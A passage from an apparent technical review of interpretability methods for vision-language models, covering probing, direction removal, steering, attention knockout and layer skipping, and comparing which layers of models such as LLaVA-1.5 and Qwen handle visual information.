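A common shortcut is to remove only the direction that the original probe used, but this can leave the same information elsewhere in the hidden state. In Jiang's example, a hidden state contains the same label twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that copy gives (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read the second copy perfectly. The model's accuracy will collapse if later layers use the first copy and stay the same if they use the second. Either way, the hidden state still contains the label, so the result doesn't show whether the model needs it.

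Jiang found that information can remain after a probe's direction is removed, using small models trained to track a changing state, such as whether a string has so far contained an odd or even number of ones. In one model, a new probe scored 98.8% after the removal, compared with 98.7% before. On two of the tasks, removing a single direction reduced the models' accuracy by no more than 4.9%, which might suggest that they didn't use the information.

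Repeatedly removing directions reversed that conclusion. In nine of ten combinations of model and task, it reduced the models' accuracy above chance by between 78 and 98%, while removing equally many random directions reduced it by at most 4%. One individual training run was an exception. After 23 directions were removed, a new probe scored 51.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the model did its task as well as before. In that run, the model did not need the information in linearly readable form at that layer.

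Removing a single direction also gives a different layer-wise profile from probing. In Pythia-160M, a 12-layer text model that Jiang trained to track how deeply brackets were nested, the probe peaked at layer 11 with 98.8%. Removing the probe's direction reduced accuracy most at layer 7, by 30 points. Because the removal left the depth information in place, this result shows where the model is most sensitive to losing one direction, not where it relies most on depth information.

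The same test for 120 dog breeds could remove up to 120 directions per round. Ten rounds could remove 1,200 of the 4,096 dimensions in LLaVA-1.5-7B, so the comparison with random directions would be essential. The researcher would also need to ask a question that depends on the breed. If the model uses the breed information at that layer to name the dog, removing it should affect the answer to "Which breed is this?" but not the answer to "Does this image show an animal?"

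### Steering the image tokens

Steering adds a direction instead of removing one. Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) combined steering with layer-wise probes in *Line of Sight*, a study of LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which connects CLIP to Vicuna-7B. They averaged the image tokens at each layer and trained linear probes to choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Throughout the model, the probes did about as well as classifiers trained on the output of self-supervised vision networks, which learn from images without labels.

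To find out whether the class information affected the model's answers, they chose 50 random pairs of classes. For each pair, they computed

v = (mean state for the target class) − (mean state for the original class),

using the averaged image tokens. They then added a multiple of v to every image token at one layer while the model answered questions about a picture of the original class. GPT-4o mini rated how far each answer had moved towards the target and whether it was still coherent. Human raters largely agreed with its scores.

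The vectors changed the answers in the intended direction. When Rajaram and colleagues steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, which kept the outdoor setting. It described two lions as two people in lion costumes under moderate steering, and as two people with backpacks when the steering was stronger. This is good evidence that later processing responds to the class information in the image tokens, since a vector that only disrupted the model would be unlikely to produce such specific descriptions.

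Steering worked best in the earlier layers and was much less effective in later ones. Hidden states grow in magnitude with depth, so a steering vector of fixed size might have less effect in later layers for that reason alone. But Rajaram and colleagues tried a range of strengths and compared layers by how much steering they achieved for a given loss of coherence, which partly guards against this problem.

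Rajaram and colleagues also made steering vectors from text. One kind came from the output matrix's vectors for the two class names, and the other from the model's hidden states when it processed the names as text. Neither steered the image tokens any better than random vectors did, so the model must encode a class differently in these image tokens than in words. They point out that image tokens become more word-like in later layers, but by then the model makes little use of them.

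### Readable after it has stopped mattering

They tested this last point by setting all the image tokens to zero at one layer and letting the model continue. This ruined the descriptions when done in early layers, but had almost no effect on their coherence after layer 12 of 32. Probes could still read the image's class from the same tokens in later layers, probably because the residual connection carries the information forward whether or not any other position uses it.

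Coherence is a weak measure here because a fluent description of the wrong picture would also score well. The decline in steering is more direct evidence for the same conclusion, because the steering score depended on what the model described. Yoshida and colleagues add a test of whether the answers are correct.

The diagrams had five labelled nodes connected by arrows, and the questions covered eleven properties. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the colour of node A correctly 95.5% of the time, but the direction of the arrow between nodes A and B only 53.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Linear probes could still read the direction from the model's hidden states. In pilot runs, the probes had taken shortcuts by using a patch's shape and position as well as its colour, but adding diagrams without the relevant node or arrow had already removed these shortcuts.

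For the causal test, Yoshida and colleagues took the image positions where a probe beat chance, replaced the hidden state at each with the average over all images and positions, and measured the model's accuracy. They then did the same with an equal number of random positions. The table gives the first accuracy minus the second in percentage points, so a negative number means that replacing the selected positions did more damage. Layer 0 is the input to the language model, which has 36 layers.

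| Property | Layer 0 | Layer 18 | Layer 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node shape | −52.0 | −10.4 | 0.0 |
| Number of incoming arrows | −19.7 | −3.9 | 0.0 |
| Arrow colour | −28.8 | −30.7 | 0.0 |
| Arrow style (solid or dashed) | −9.1 | −4.5 | 0.0 |
| Whether two nodes are connected | −2.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Arrow direction | −0.5 | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| Whether a two-step path exists | −0.3 | −1.8 | +0.1 |
| Number of nodes labelled A | −3.7 | −0.8 | +0.1 |

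Node colour, node shape and arrow colour clearly passed the test. Arrow style and the number of incoming arrows showed smaller effects. The number of nodes labelled A had little effect in the language model, but replacing its positions at layer 14 of the vision encoder lowered accuracy by 24.4 points. Probes could read the total number of arrows from almost every position, which left nothing to compare those positions with, so Yoshida and colleagues tested it separately. When they replaced only the better half of the positions, accuracy fell by 14.9 to 21.7 points more than when they replaced random positions, except at the last layer they tested. Node colour also passed on flowcharts, with a difference of 44.0 points at layer 0 and 29.8 at layer 18.

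At layer 35, replacing image tokens made almost no difference for any property, although the probes were about as accurate there as at layer 0. This matches the finding from LLaVA-NeXT, in a newer model and with a better measure. The layer at which the image tokens stop mattering seems to depend on the property. At layer 18, the model still relied on them as much as at the start for arrow colour, but much less for node shape.

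The model may still use arrow direction despite the near-zero results, because its answers were already close to guessing and there was little accuracy to lose. The test also replaced image tokens, whereas the probes for arrow properties had done best at the words in the question that named the nodes. A better test would be to steer the hidden states at those words and check whether the answers improve.

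Replacing a whole hidden state also removes information that the probe never used. If the selected patches show node A, replacing their hidden states may make it impossible to answer any question about node A. The results therefore establish that the model uses these positions, but not that it uses the directions that the probes found.

### When steering works for the wrong reason

The last token is a natural place to steer if the probes were trained there. In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) steered six models at this token, with sizes from 4 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the difference in the token's hidden state across 100 pairs of images, one with a concept and one without it. Adding the resulting vector at the best layer made the models name the concept 75% of the time on average for emotions,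 59% for objects, and about 25% for visual styles and abstract concepts such as justice.

In Gemma 3, emotions were easiest to induce in the middle layers and abstract concepts near the end. Deng and colleagues conclude that abstract concepts form late. A simpler possibility is that a vector taken from the last token already contains the word the model is about to produce. Adding that vector just before the output could raise the word's score without affecting how the model processes the image.

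Deng and colleagues also found that steering at five times the normal strength made the text more similar to the target concept, but the success rate collapsed in the last layers because the model could no longer produce the right words in order. When they subtracted a concept's vector, the model mentioned the concept less often, yet its internal score for the corresponding word rose sharply. They suggest that the model compensates by drawing more heavily on the image through cross-attention layers. They did not test this, and these six models have no separate cross-attention layers, since the image tokens are part of the ordinary sequence. The subtraction may instead have produced hidden states unlike any that the later layers normally receive.

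*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention move hidden states outside their natural range. Sometimes this is harmless because the change does not affect what later layers compute. But an unnatural state can also activate a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, and that pathway may produce the behaviour the researcher expected.

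Adding a probe's weight vector to a hidden state can change the model's answer even if the model ignores the feature the probe uses. Suppose the hidden state is (p, q, r), where p and q are both 1 for a beagle and −1 for a basset hound, and r is 0 for every real photograph. Later layers output "beagle" if p + r is positive and ignore q. A probe could use q to tell the breeds apart. Since r never varies, training without a weight penalty would leave the probe's weight for r at its random starting value, so the final weights might be (0, 1, 1). Adding twice this vector to a basset hound's state, (−1, −1, 0), gives (−1, 1, 2). Now p + r is 1, so the answer changes to "beagle". The researcher would conclude that the model uses q, but the change came entirely from r, which plays no part in how the model recognises real dogs.

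In this example, adding the difference between the breeds' mean states is safer than adding the probe's weights. The difference is (2, 2, 0), and adding it to the basset hound's state gives (1, 1, 0), the state of a real beagle. This edit still can't show whether the model uses p or q, because it changes both. In real models, hidden states vary within each class, so even adding a mean difference can produce an unnatural combination, especially if the researcher multiplies the difference by a large number.

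Random vectors of the same length are a useful control, but they don't solve this problem, because a random vector is unlikely to activate the same pathway as the probe's weights. Measuring how far the altered states lie from natural ones isn't enough either, since a large deviation may be harmless and a small one may be misleading. As *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out, nobody knows which successful interventions in a real network worked for the right reason, so a method can't be checked against known answers.

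### Used, but outweighed

A model can also use information too weakly to change its answer. In *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, Zhou (2026) tested this with 355 pairs of edited photographs of construction sites. In each pair, the same worker stood close to an excavator in one picture and well away from it in the other. Zhou asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B whether the worker was in danger of being struck.

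Linear probes could tell near from far in scenes they had not been trained on, with AUROCs of 0.82 for Qwen and 0.91 for InternVL. Yet the models reported a hazard in 74% and 100% of the far scenes. Zhou describes the decision with a score S, which is positive when the model favours "HAZARD" over "SAFE":

S = b + Δr + ε.

Here r is 1 for a near worker and 0 for a far one, Δ is the average effect of moving the worker closer, b is the average score for far scenes, and ε is the remaining variation. For Qwen, b was 0.68 and Δ was 0.62. For InternVL, b was 8.03 and Δ was 1.03, so moving the worker away lowered the average score only from 9.06 to 8.03.

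Distance had some influence on InternVL, whose score was higher for the near version in 73% of the pairs. Its answers didn't show this because they were all "HAZARD". The combination of a worker and an excavator mattered far more. When Zhou removed the worker from the far scenes, Qwen's rate of hazard warnings fell from 76% to 11%.

Attempts to correct the false alarms show that a direction a probe can read may have almost no influence on the output. A probe distinguished Qwen's false alarms from the far scenes that Qwen correctly called safe, with an AUROC of 0.795. Steering against the corresponding direction increased the share of far scenes called safe by only 0.3 percentage points. Zhou cautions against drawing strong conclusions from failed interventions, since visual information can reach the answer by several routes and a model may switch to another when one is blocked.

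Zhou had more success using the near/far probe as a switch, steering Qwen away from "HAZARD" only when the probe indicated that the worker was far away. The share of far scenes called safe rose from 21.7% to 57.5%, while the share of near scenes called hazardous fell from 85.6% to 77.5%. Requiring a higher score to report a hazard would have raised the share of far scenes called safe to only 35.5% for the same drop in near scenes called hazardous. The distance information was therefore good enough to improve Qwen's decisions, but the probe supplied it from outside, so the improvement doesn't show that Qwen normally uses it this way. The same method changed none of InternVL's answers.

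The probe may also have learned something narrower than distance. Its AUROC was only 0.521, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, on unedited photographs for which inspectors had judged whether a worker was within the excavator's reach. These photographs often showed several workers from varied angles, which makes the task harder, but with a score this low it is unclear whether Qwen represents the distance in a comparable way outside the edited scenes.

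## Do other methods point to the same layers?

Besides probing, researchers have looked for the layers that handle visual information by cutting connections between tokens, bypassing layers, deleting the image partway through the model and translating intermediate hidden states into words. Several of these studies used LLaVA-1.5-7B, where Yu and Lee's breed probes suggest a transition somewhere between layers 11 and 15. On that model, most methods indicate that text tokens take in visual information in roughly layers 6 to 15, and that the answer forms at the last token from about layer 12 onwards. The results conflict on whether the first few layers do anything useful with the image.

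### Cutting connections between tokens

Blocking attention from one group of tokens to another shows whether the answer depends on that connection. Researchers call this attention knockout, and they do it by extending the causal mask to the chosen connections. In their study of cross-modal information flow, Zhang and colleagues blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time. They measured how far the probability of the model's correct answer moved from its original value p₁ to a new value p₂:

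change = 100 × (p₂ − p₁) / p₁.

One experiment used about 5,500 questions of six types, such as "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?" In LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, stopping the question tokens from attending to the image lowered the answer's probability in two ranges of layers. The drop averaged about 60% in layers 0–4. Around layer 10, it averaged about 21% for four of the six question types and less for the other two. Stopping the last token from attending to the question lowered the probability by up to 30%, mainly in the middle layers. Stopping the last token from attending directly to the image made almost no difference.

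Zhang and colleagues conclude that visual information travels from the image to the question tokens and then to the last token. The early drop came mostly from patches that did not show the objects in the question, and the later one from patches that did. The layer numbers are approximate, because a nine-layer block centred on layer 10 covers layers 6 to 14. Zhang and colleagues report the same order in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but with a smaller early drop.

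Yu and Lee's breed probes already improve at layer 1. At layer 0, the question tokens hold only words, so any breed information in the last token at layer 1 must have come directly from the image tokens. If this direct route matters as little for their yes/no question as it did for these six types, the model may not use the breed information that the last token picks up so early.

### Bypassing layers

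Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, combined knockout with layer skipping. To skip the first six layers, for example, they copied each image token's input vector to the seventh layer and blocked the text from attending to the image in the first six. The later layers can still use the image, but the first six have not processed it.

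The results were averaged over six benchmarks and rescaled so that 1 is the unmodified model's score and 0 is its score with no image at any layer. Skipping the first six layers left every model above 0.9. Performance fell to 0 only when about half of the network was skipped.

They also skipped five layers at a time. Performance fell most when the skipped layers were around layer 8 in LLaVA-1.5-7B (about 25% of the way through), layer 16 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B (44%) and layer 12 in InternVL2-8B (38%). Skipping five layers at the very beginning or end had no effect. Text depends much more on the early layers. Skipping just a few of them brought performance on text-only benchmarks close to guessing. Palacios and colleagues suggest that these layers assemble word pieces into concepts, a step image tokens don't need.

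Comparing layer skipping with knockout alone shows whether a layer processes the image tokens or passes their contents to the text. In LLaVA, both interventions were harmful in the same layers. In OneVision, knockout in layers 6–12 had no effect but skipping those layers did a lot of harm, so they must be processing the image tokens before the contents pass to the text.

Fine-tuning points to a similar range of layers. Palacios and colleagues repeated the second stage of LLaVA's training but updated only the projector and layers 6–16. The resulting model reached 98.9% of the fully trained model's performance across 20 benchmarks and took 86% as long to train. Training the other 21 layers instead gave 93.7% of the fully trained model's performance.

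Part of that gap may come from general damage to the model rather than from how it processes images. The model with trained outer layers also fell to 91.7% of normal performance on text-only benchmarks, including a score of 41.9% instead of 60.5% on CommonsenseQA. But the advantage of the middle layers tended to be larger on benchmarks that depend more on the image, which general damage would not easily explain. In OneVision, where text performance did not drop, training layers 8–25 still worked better than training the rest (100.4% versus 98.0%).

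### When the last token holds the class, and when it holds the answer

Palacios and colleagues also examined the last token without training a classifier. They used seven image collections, including flower species and dishes of food, and took ten classes from each. The prompt listed the ten classes as lettered options. For each image, they found the k = 30 images whose last-token states were closest and calculated the share that belonged to the same class. Averaged over n images, this gives the label overlap:

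overlap = (1/nk) Σ (number of the k neighbours in the same class).

The answer letters changed from one image to the next, so the same flower might be option A in one prompt and option F in another. The overlap still peaked at about 0.9, compared with about 0.1 for random neighbours. The peak was at layer 12 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 20 in OneVision and layer 16 in InternVL2. The overlap then fell below 0.4 as the states regrouped by answer letter.

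Images of the same class cluster together even when their answers are different letters, which supports Yu and Lee's account of the middle layers. A shared answer word could explain why their probes' accuracy recovers after a rewording, but it cannot explain this clustering. The question also required the model to identify the class, unlike a question about whether a dog is an animal. The clustering weakens in later layers, but a trained probe might still detect the class there.

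On four multiple-choice benchmarks, a linear probe for the correct answer levelled off near layer 14 in LLaVA, 16 in InternVL2 and 20 in OneVision, at about the accuracy of the full model. The logit lens reached that level later. This method applies the model's output matrix E to an intermediate hidden state:

P(ℓ) = softmax(E h(ℓ)).

This method gives the words the model would favour if it stopped at layer ℓ. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, Zhang and colleagues found that the probability of the correct answer in lowercase rose from near 0 to between 20% and 70% around the middle layers. After layer 20, the capitalised form gradually replaced it. The 7B model behaved similarly, but LLaVA-NeXT with Llama 3 produced the capitalised answer directly, so not all of these models have a separate stage for correcting the answer's form.

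The logit lens tends to detect an answer later than a probe because it uses the fixed directions of the output matrix, whereas a probe can learn its own. In *Where Does Vision Meet Language?*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) took answers directly from intermediate layers of Qwen2.5-VL and found accuracy near zero before layer 18. They conclude that the model has not yet combined the image with the text in those earlier layers. But the hidden state could already contain the right answer in a form that the output matrix cannot decode.

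The lens gives a different picture for image tokens. Neo and colleagues (2024) applied it to them and found that they become progressively more aligned with language as depth increases, according to the summary in Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*. Palacios and colleagues found something similar with a measure called information imbalance, which compares image prompts with prompts that replace the image with a caption:

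Δ = (2/N²) Σ rᵢ.

Here N is the number of examples. The nearest neighbour of example i among the image prompts has rank rᵢ among i's neighbours in the caption prompts. Δ is about 1 if the two sets of states are unrelated and close to 0 if they have the same neighbours.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, images and captions matched best in layers 6–13 at the last token. When Palacios and colleagues averaged the final 30% of the image tokens instead, the match was best in layers 18–32. The imbalance there was 0.14, compared with 0.33 in layers 6–17, where a lower value means a better match. Before instruction tuning, the imbalance in the late layers was about the same, at 0.13. So the layer at which an image starts to resemble text depends on which tokens researchers examine.

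### Deleting the image partway through

Song and colleagues set all image tokens to zero at one layer and measured accuracy on six benchmarks, using seven models. This nearly destroyed performance in early layers but made little difference after layers 18–20. Rajaram and colleagues had earlier put this cutoff at layer 12 in LLaVA-NeXT, but they measured coherence, which is a weaker measure than accuracy.

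In *VisiPruner*, Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) removed the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B instead of zeroing them. Removing them from layer 20 onwards lowered accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, from 61.95% to 59.13%. Removing them from layer 26 onwards left it at 61.91%. They also measured where the few most influential image tokens stopped affecting the last token, which was at layer 23.9 on average. LLaVA-1.5-7B therefore seems to finish using the image somewhere between layers 18 and 26, depending on the questions and on how large a drop in accuracy counts.

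Song and colleagues also found that accuracy dipped again in LLaVA-1.5 and three other models when they zeroed the image tokens at a late layer, such as layer 29. They call this a "review" and compare it to a person glancing back at a picture before answering. The Qwen models did not show this dip.

Lost information is a poor explanation for why accuracy is lower when the image is zeroed at layer 29 than at layer 25. By layer 29, the text has received everything it had received by layer 25, so if only missing information mattered, accuracy should be at least as high. Fan and colleagues also removed the image before layer 29 on GQA with almost no loss of accuracy.

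The zeros may have caused the harm. In Vicuna, an image token with a hidden state of zero has a key of zero, so its attention score is 0 for every query. If most text tokens have negative scores at that layer, the 576 zeroed image tokens will take up much of the attention. Song and colleagues have some independent evidence that layer 29 is unusual, since the unmodified model's attention to the image differs more from the final layer's at layer 29 than at the layers just before it. But a change in attention does not show that the model needs to use the image again.

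### Why the information decomposition deserves less weight

Wu and colleagues applied information decomposition to LLaVA-1.5-7B, basing their estimates on the average of the image tokens and the average of the question tokens at each layer. The information available only from the question rose sharply in the late layers, reaching 82% of the total in the last layer. They interpret this as visual information being translated into language. The curves for LLaVA-1.6-7B were nearly identical.

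The estimates cannot be literal amounts of information. In the last layer, the four parts add up to 13.6 bits for LogicalObj questions, whose yes/no answers contain at most one bit. Wu and colleagues call their method a proxy rather than an exact measurement, so the shape of the curves could still be informative.

Their own knockout experiment also casts doubt on that. They blocked attention from the question to the image in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6-7B, so the question tokens could contain nothing about the image unless some unblocked token between the two passed information along. Yet for questions about an object's position, the question-only part rose by 9.5%. The late surge is therefore weak evidence for when visual information reaches the question tokens, because it can occur when they contain none.

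### The layers side by side

| Method | Study | Tokens | Model (layers) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breed probe under changed prompts | Yu and Lee | Last token | LLaVA-1.5-7B (32) | Transition between 11 and 15 |
| Skipping five layers | Palacios and colleagues | Image tokens | LLaVA-1.5-7B (32) | Most damage around 8 |
| | | | InternVL2-8B (32) | Around 12 |
| | | | OneVision-1.5-4B (36) | Around 16 |
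| Same-class neighbours | Palacios and colleagues | Last token | LLaVA / InternVL2 / OneVision | Peak at 12 / 16 / 20 |
| Linear probe for the answer | Palacios and colleagues | Last token | LLaVA / InternVL2 / OneVision | Levels off near 14 / 16 / 20 |
| Fine-tuning selected layers | Palacios and colleagues | All | LLaVA-1.5-7B (32) | 6–16 nearly sufficient |
| Attention knockout | Zhang and colleagues | Image to question | LLaVA-1.5-13B (40) | 0–4 and around 10 |
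| Knockout and token removal | Fan and colleagues | Image to text | LLaVA-1.5-7B (32) | Transfer from about 9; image dispensable by 26 |
| Zeroing at one layer | Song and colleagues | Image tokens | LLaVA-1.5-7B (32) | Little effect after 18–20, except for a late dip |
| Information decomposition | Wu and colleagues | Averages of image and question tokens | LLaVA-1.5-7B (32) | Image-only peak at 0–1; question-only surge from about 19 |

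For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the main results form a plausible sequence. The text relies most on the image around layers 8 and 9, the last token's representations cluster by image class at layer 12, and the answer is linearly readable by layer 14. The eight layers in which *ViCA* lets text attend to the image also fit, apart from the first two. Differences of one or two layers mean little, since the studies number layers differently and the interventions cover several layers at once.

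### Do the early layers do visual work?

Zhang and colleagues' early drop suggests that the first layers pass general visual information to the question. Fan and colleagues give a different explanation. Attention weights must add up to one, so when a researcher blocks the image tokens, the weight they would have received moves to the text tokens and may disrupt them. To separate this effect from a loss of information, they added up the weights of all the image tokens and gave the total to one randomly chosen image token k:

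A′(i, k) = Σ A(i, v), with the sum over all image tokens v.

All other image tokens got a weight of zero. The table shows accuracy on GQA, which was 61.95% without any intervention.

| Layers | Blocked attention | Ordinary knockout (%) | Weight moved to one image token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Text to image | 57.41 | 61.98 |
| 1–2 | Text to image, and between image tokens | 56.08 | 61.96 |
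| 1–7 | Text to image | 57.18 | 61.51 |
| 1–7 | Text to image, and between image tokens | 54.63 | 60.78 |
| Middle | Text to image | 51.73 | 49.42 |

Without an image, LLaVA-1.5-7B scores about 39% on GQA in Palacios and colleagues' tests. Ordinary knockout in layers 1–7 therefore removes about a fifth of the accuracy gained from the image, and moving the attention weight to one token restores nearly all of it. Moving the weight does not help in the middle layers, so the text tokens must be getting information from many image tokens or from a few particular ones. Blocking the 10% of image tokens with the most attention in layers 9–15 lowered accuracy to 54.09%, while blocking the 10% with the least left it at 61.93%.

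One image token could give a rough impression of the whole image, because CLIP has already mixed information between patches. But Fan and colleagues found that in layers 2–7 the attention weight could go to the system prompt instead, and average performance across four benchmarks and two models fell only from 72.6 to 72.1. The system prompt comes before the image, so it can't contain information about it. This leaves layer 1 as the only early layer in which the text might need information from the image.

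Most of the apparent conflict disappears once the claims specify which tokens they concern:

- **The image tokens have to survive the early layers.** Song and colleagues' zeroing destroys them before the middle layers can use them. Palacios and colleagues' skipping preserves them, which is why the same layers look essential in one study and dispensable in the other.
- **The early layers change the image tokens.** Wu, Kim and Akata's patch probes for walls, beds and sky improved most in these layers. Yet the benchmark scores barely fell when the image tokens bypassed them, so the answers do not depend much on this improvement. Tasks that require precise outlines might depend on it more.
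- **The last token receives some visual information early.** Yu and Lee's breed curve is good evidence of this, but the interventions suggest that most answers don't need it.

These results add to the doubts about calling layers 1–4 "visual grounding", because later processing seems to need little of what happens there. A direct test would block the text from attending to the image in layers 1–6 and train new breed probes on the last token. The freed attention weight would go to a single image token in layer 1 and to the system prompt from layer 2 onwards. If accuracy at layers 12–15 stayed the same, the early transfer would be unnecessary even for fine-grained categories.

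### Models with a different route for the image

The sequence found in LLaVA-1.5 begins later in OneVision. The reason is unclear because OneVision has a different encoder and language model, and its developers trained all of its parameters on 85 million image–text pairs before instruction tuning. Results also vary across models for Fan and colleagues' pruning method, which relies on the same three-part division of layers. It lowered GQA accuracy by 0.2 points in Qwen2-VL-7B but by 4.8 points in InternVL2.5-8B.

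Llama-3.2-Vision-90B has no image tokens in its text sequence. Its text tokens attend directly to the image encoder's output through cross-attention layers, one after every four ordinary layers. The language model's own layers therefore cannot refine the image representations before the text tokens attend to them, and the developers kept those layers' weights frozen during multimodal training. When Palacios and colleagues left only the cross-attention layers between layers 10 and 65 active, the model performed at 103.5% of its normal level. With only the other cross-attention layers active, it performed at 39.5%. So the middle of the network matters most in this model too, although a range of 56 layers locates the transfer of visual information only roughly.

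Results for early layers differ in encoder-free models. Gemma-4 12B, a 48-layer model from Google, cuts an image into 48 × 48 pixel patches and passes each through a single linear projection into the language model, without an encoder like CLIP. Harwath and colleagues tested whether the model's early layers perform the encoder's role.

In Gemma's usual prompt, text comes before the image, so the image tokens could use the text from the first layer. Harwath and colleagues gave the model 797 photographs with no caption, the right caption or wrong captions, and compared the image tokens' states across these conditions. The similarity stayed close to its maximum of 1 until layer 12 and then dropped quickly. For questions that required text, image and sound, they also processed the three separately up to a chosen layer before combining them. Accuracy stayed near the normal 40.4% when they combined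 the three by layer 12, but fell to the 25% expected from guessing when they combined them much later. The first quarter of the model therefore does process images, largely without using the text.

The choice of tokens matters again in Inkling-Small, a 42-layer encoder-free model from Thinking Machines. Its image tokens hardly respond to the accompanying text at any depth, but the model still seems to combine the two, since accuracy on the same questions fell from 43.8% to about 37% when Harwath and colleagues combined the inputs after layer 12. The tokens that mark the boundaries between text, image and sound changed sharply from that layer on, so the model seems to combine information mainly in those tokens, which a probe restricted to image tokens would miss.

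Dog breeds are still hard to separate at this stage in Gemma. Harwath and colleagues tested the image representations from layer 10, the best of the first 12 overall. A classifier using these representations identified cat and dog breeds with 53.7% accuracy, compared with 94.1% for the vision encoder DINOv2. When they grouped photographs of 15 dog breeds without using labels, the groups matched the true breeds with a score of 50.4 out of 100, compared with 85.7 for DINOv2. In LLaVA, CLIP makes the breeds easy to separate before layer 1. If probe accuracy for breeds rose across Gemma's early layers, it would show that the language model itself makes breeds easier to separate, starting from something close to raw pixels.
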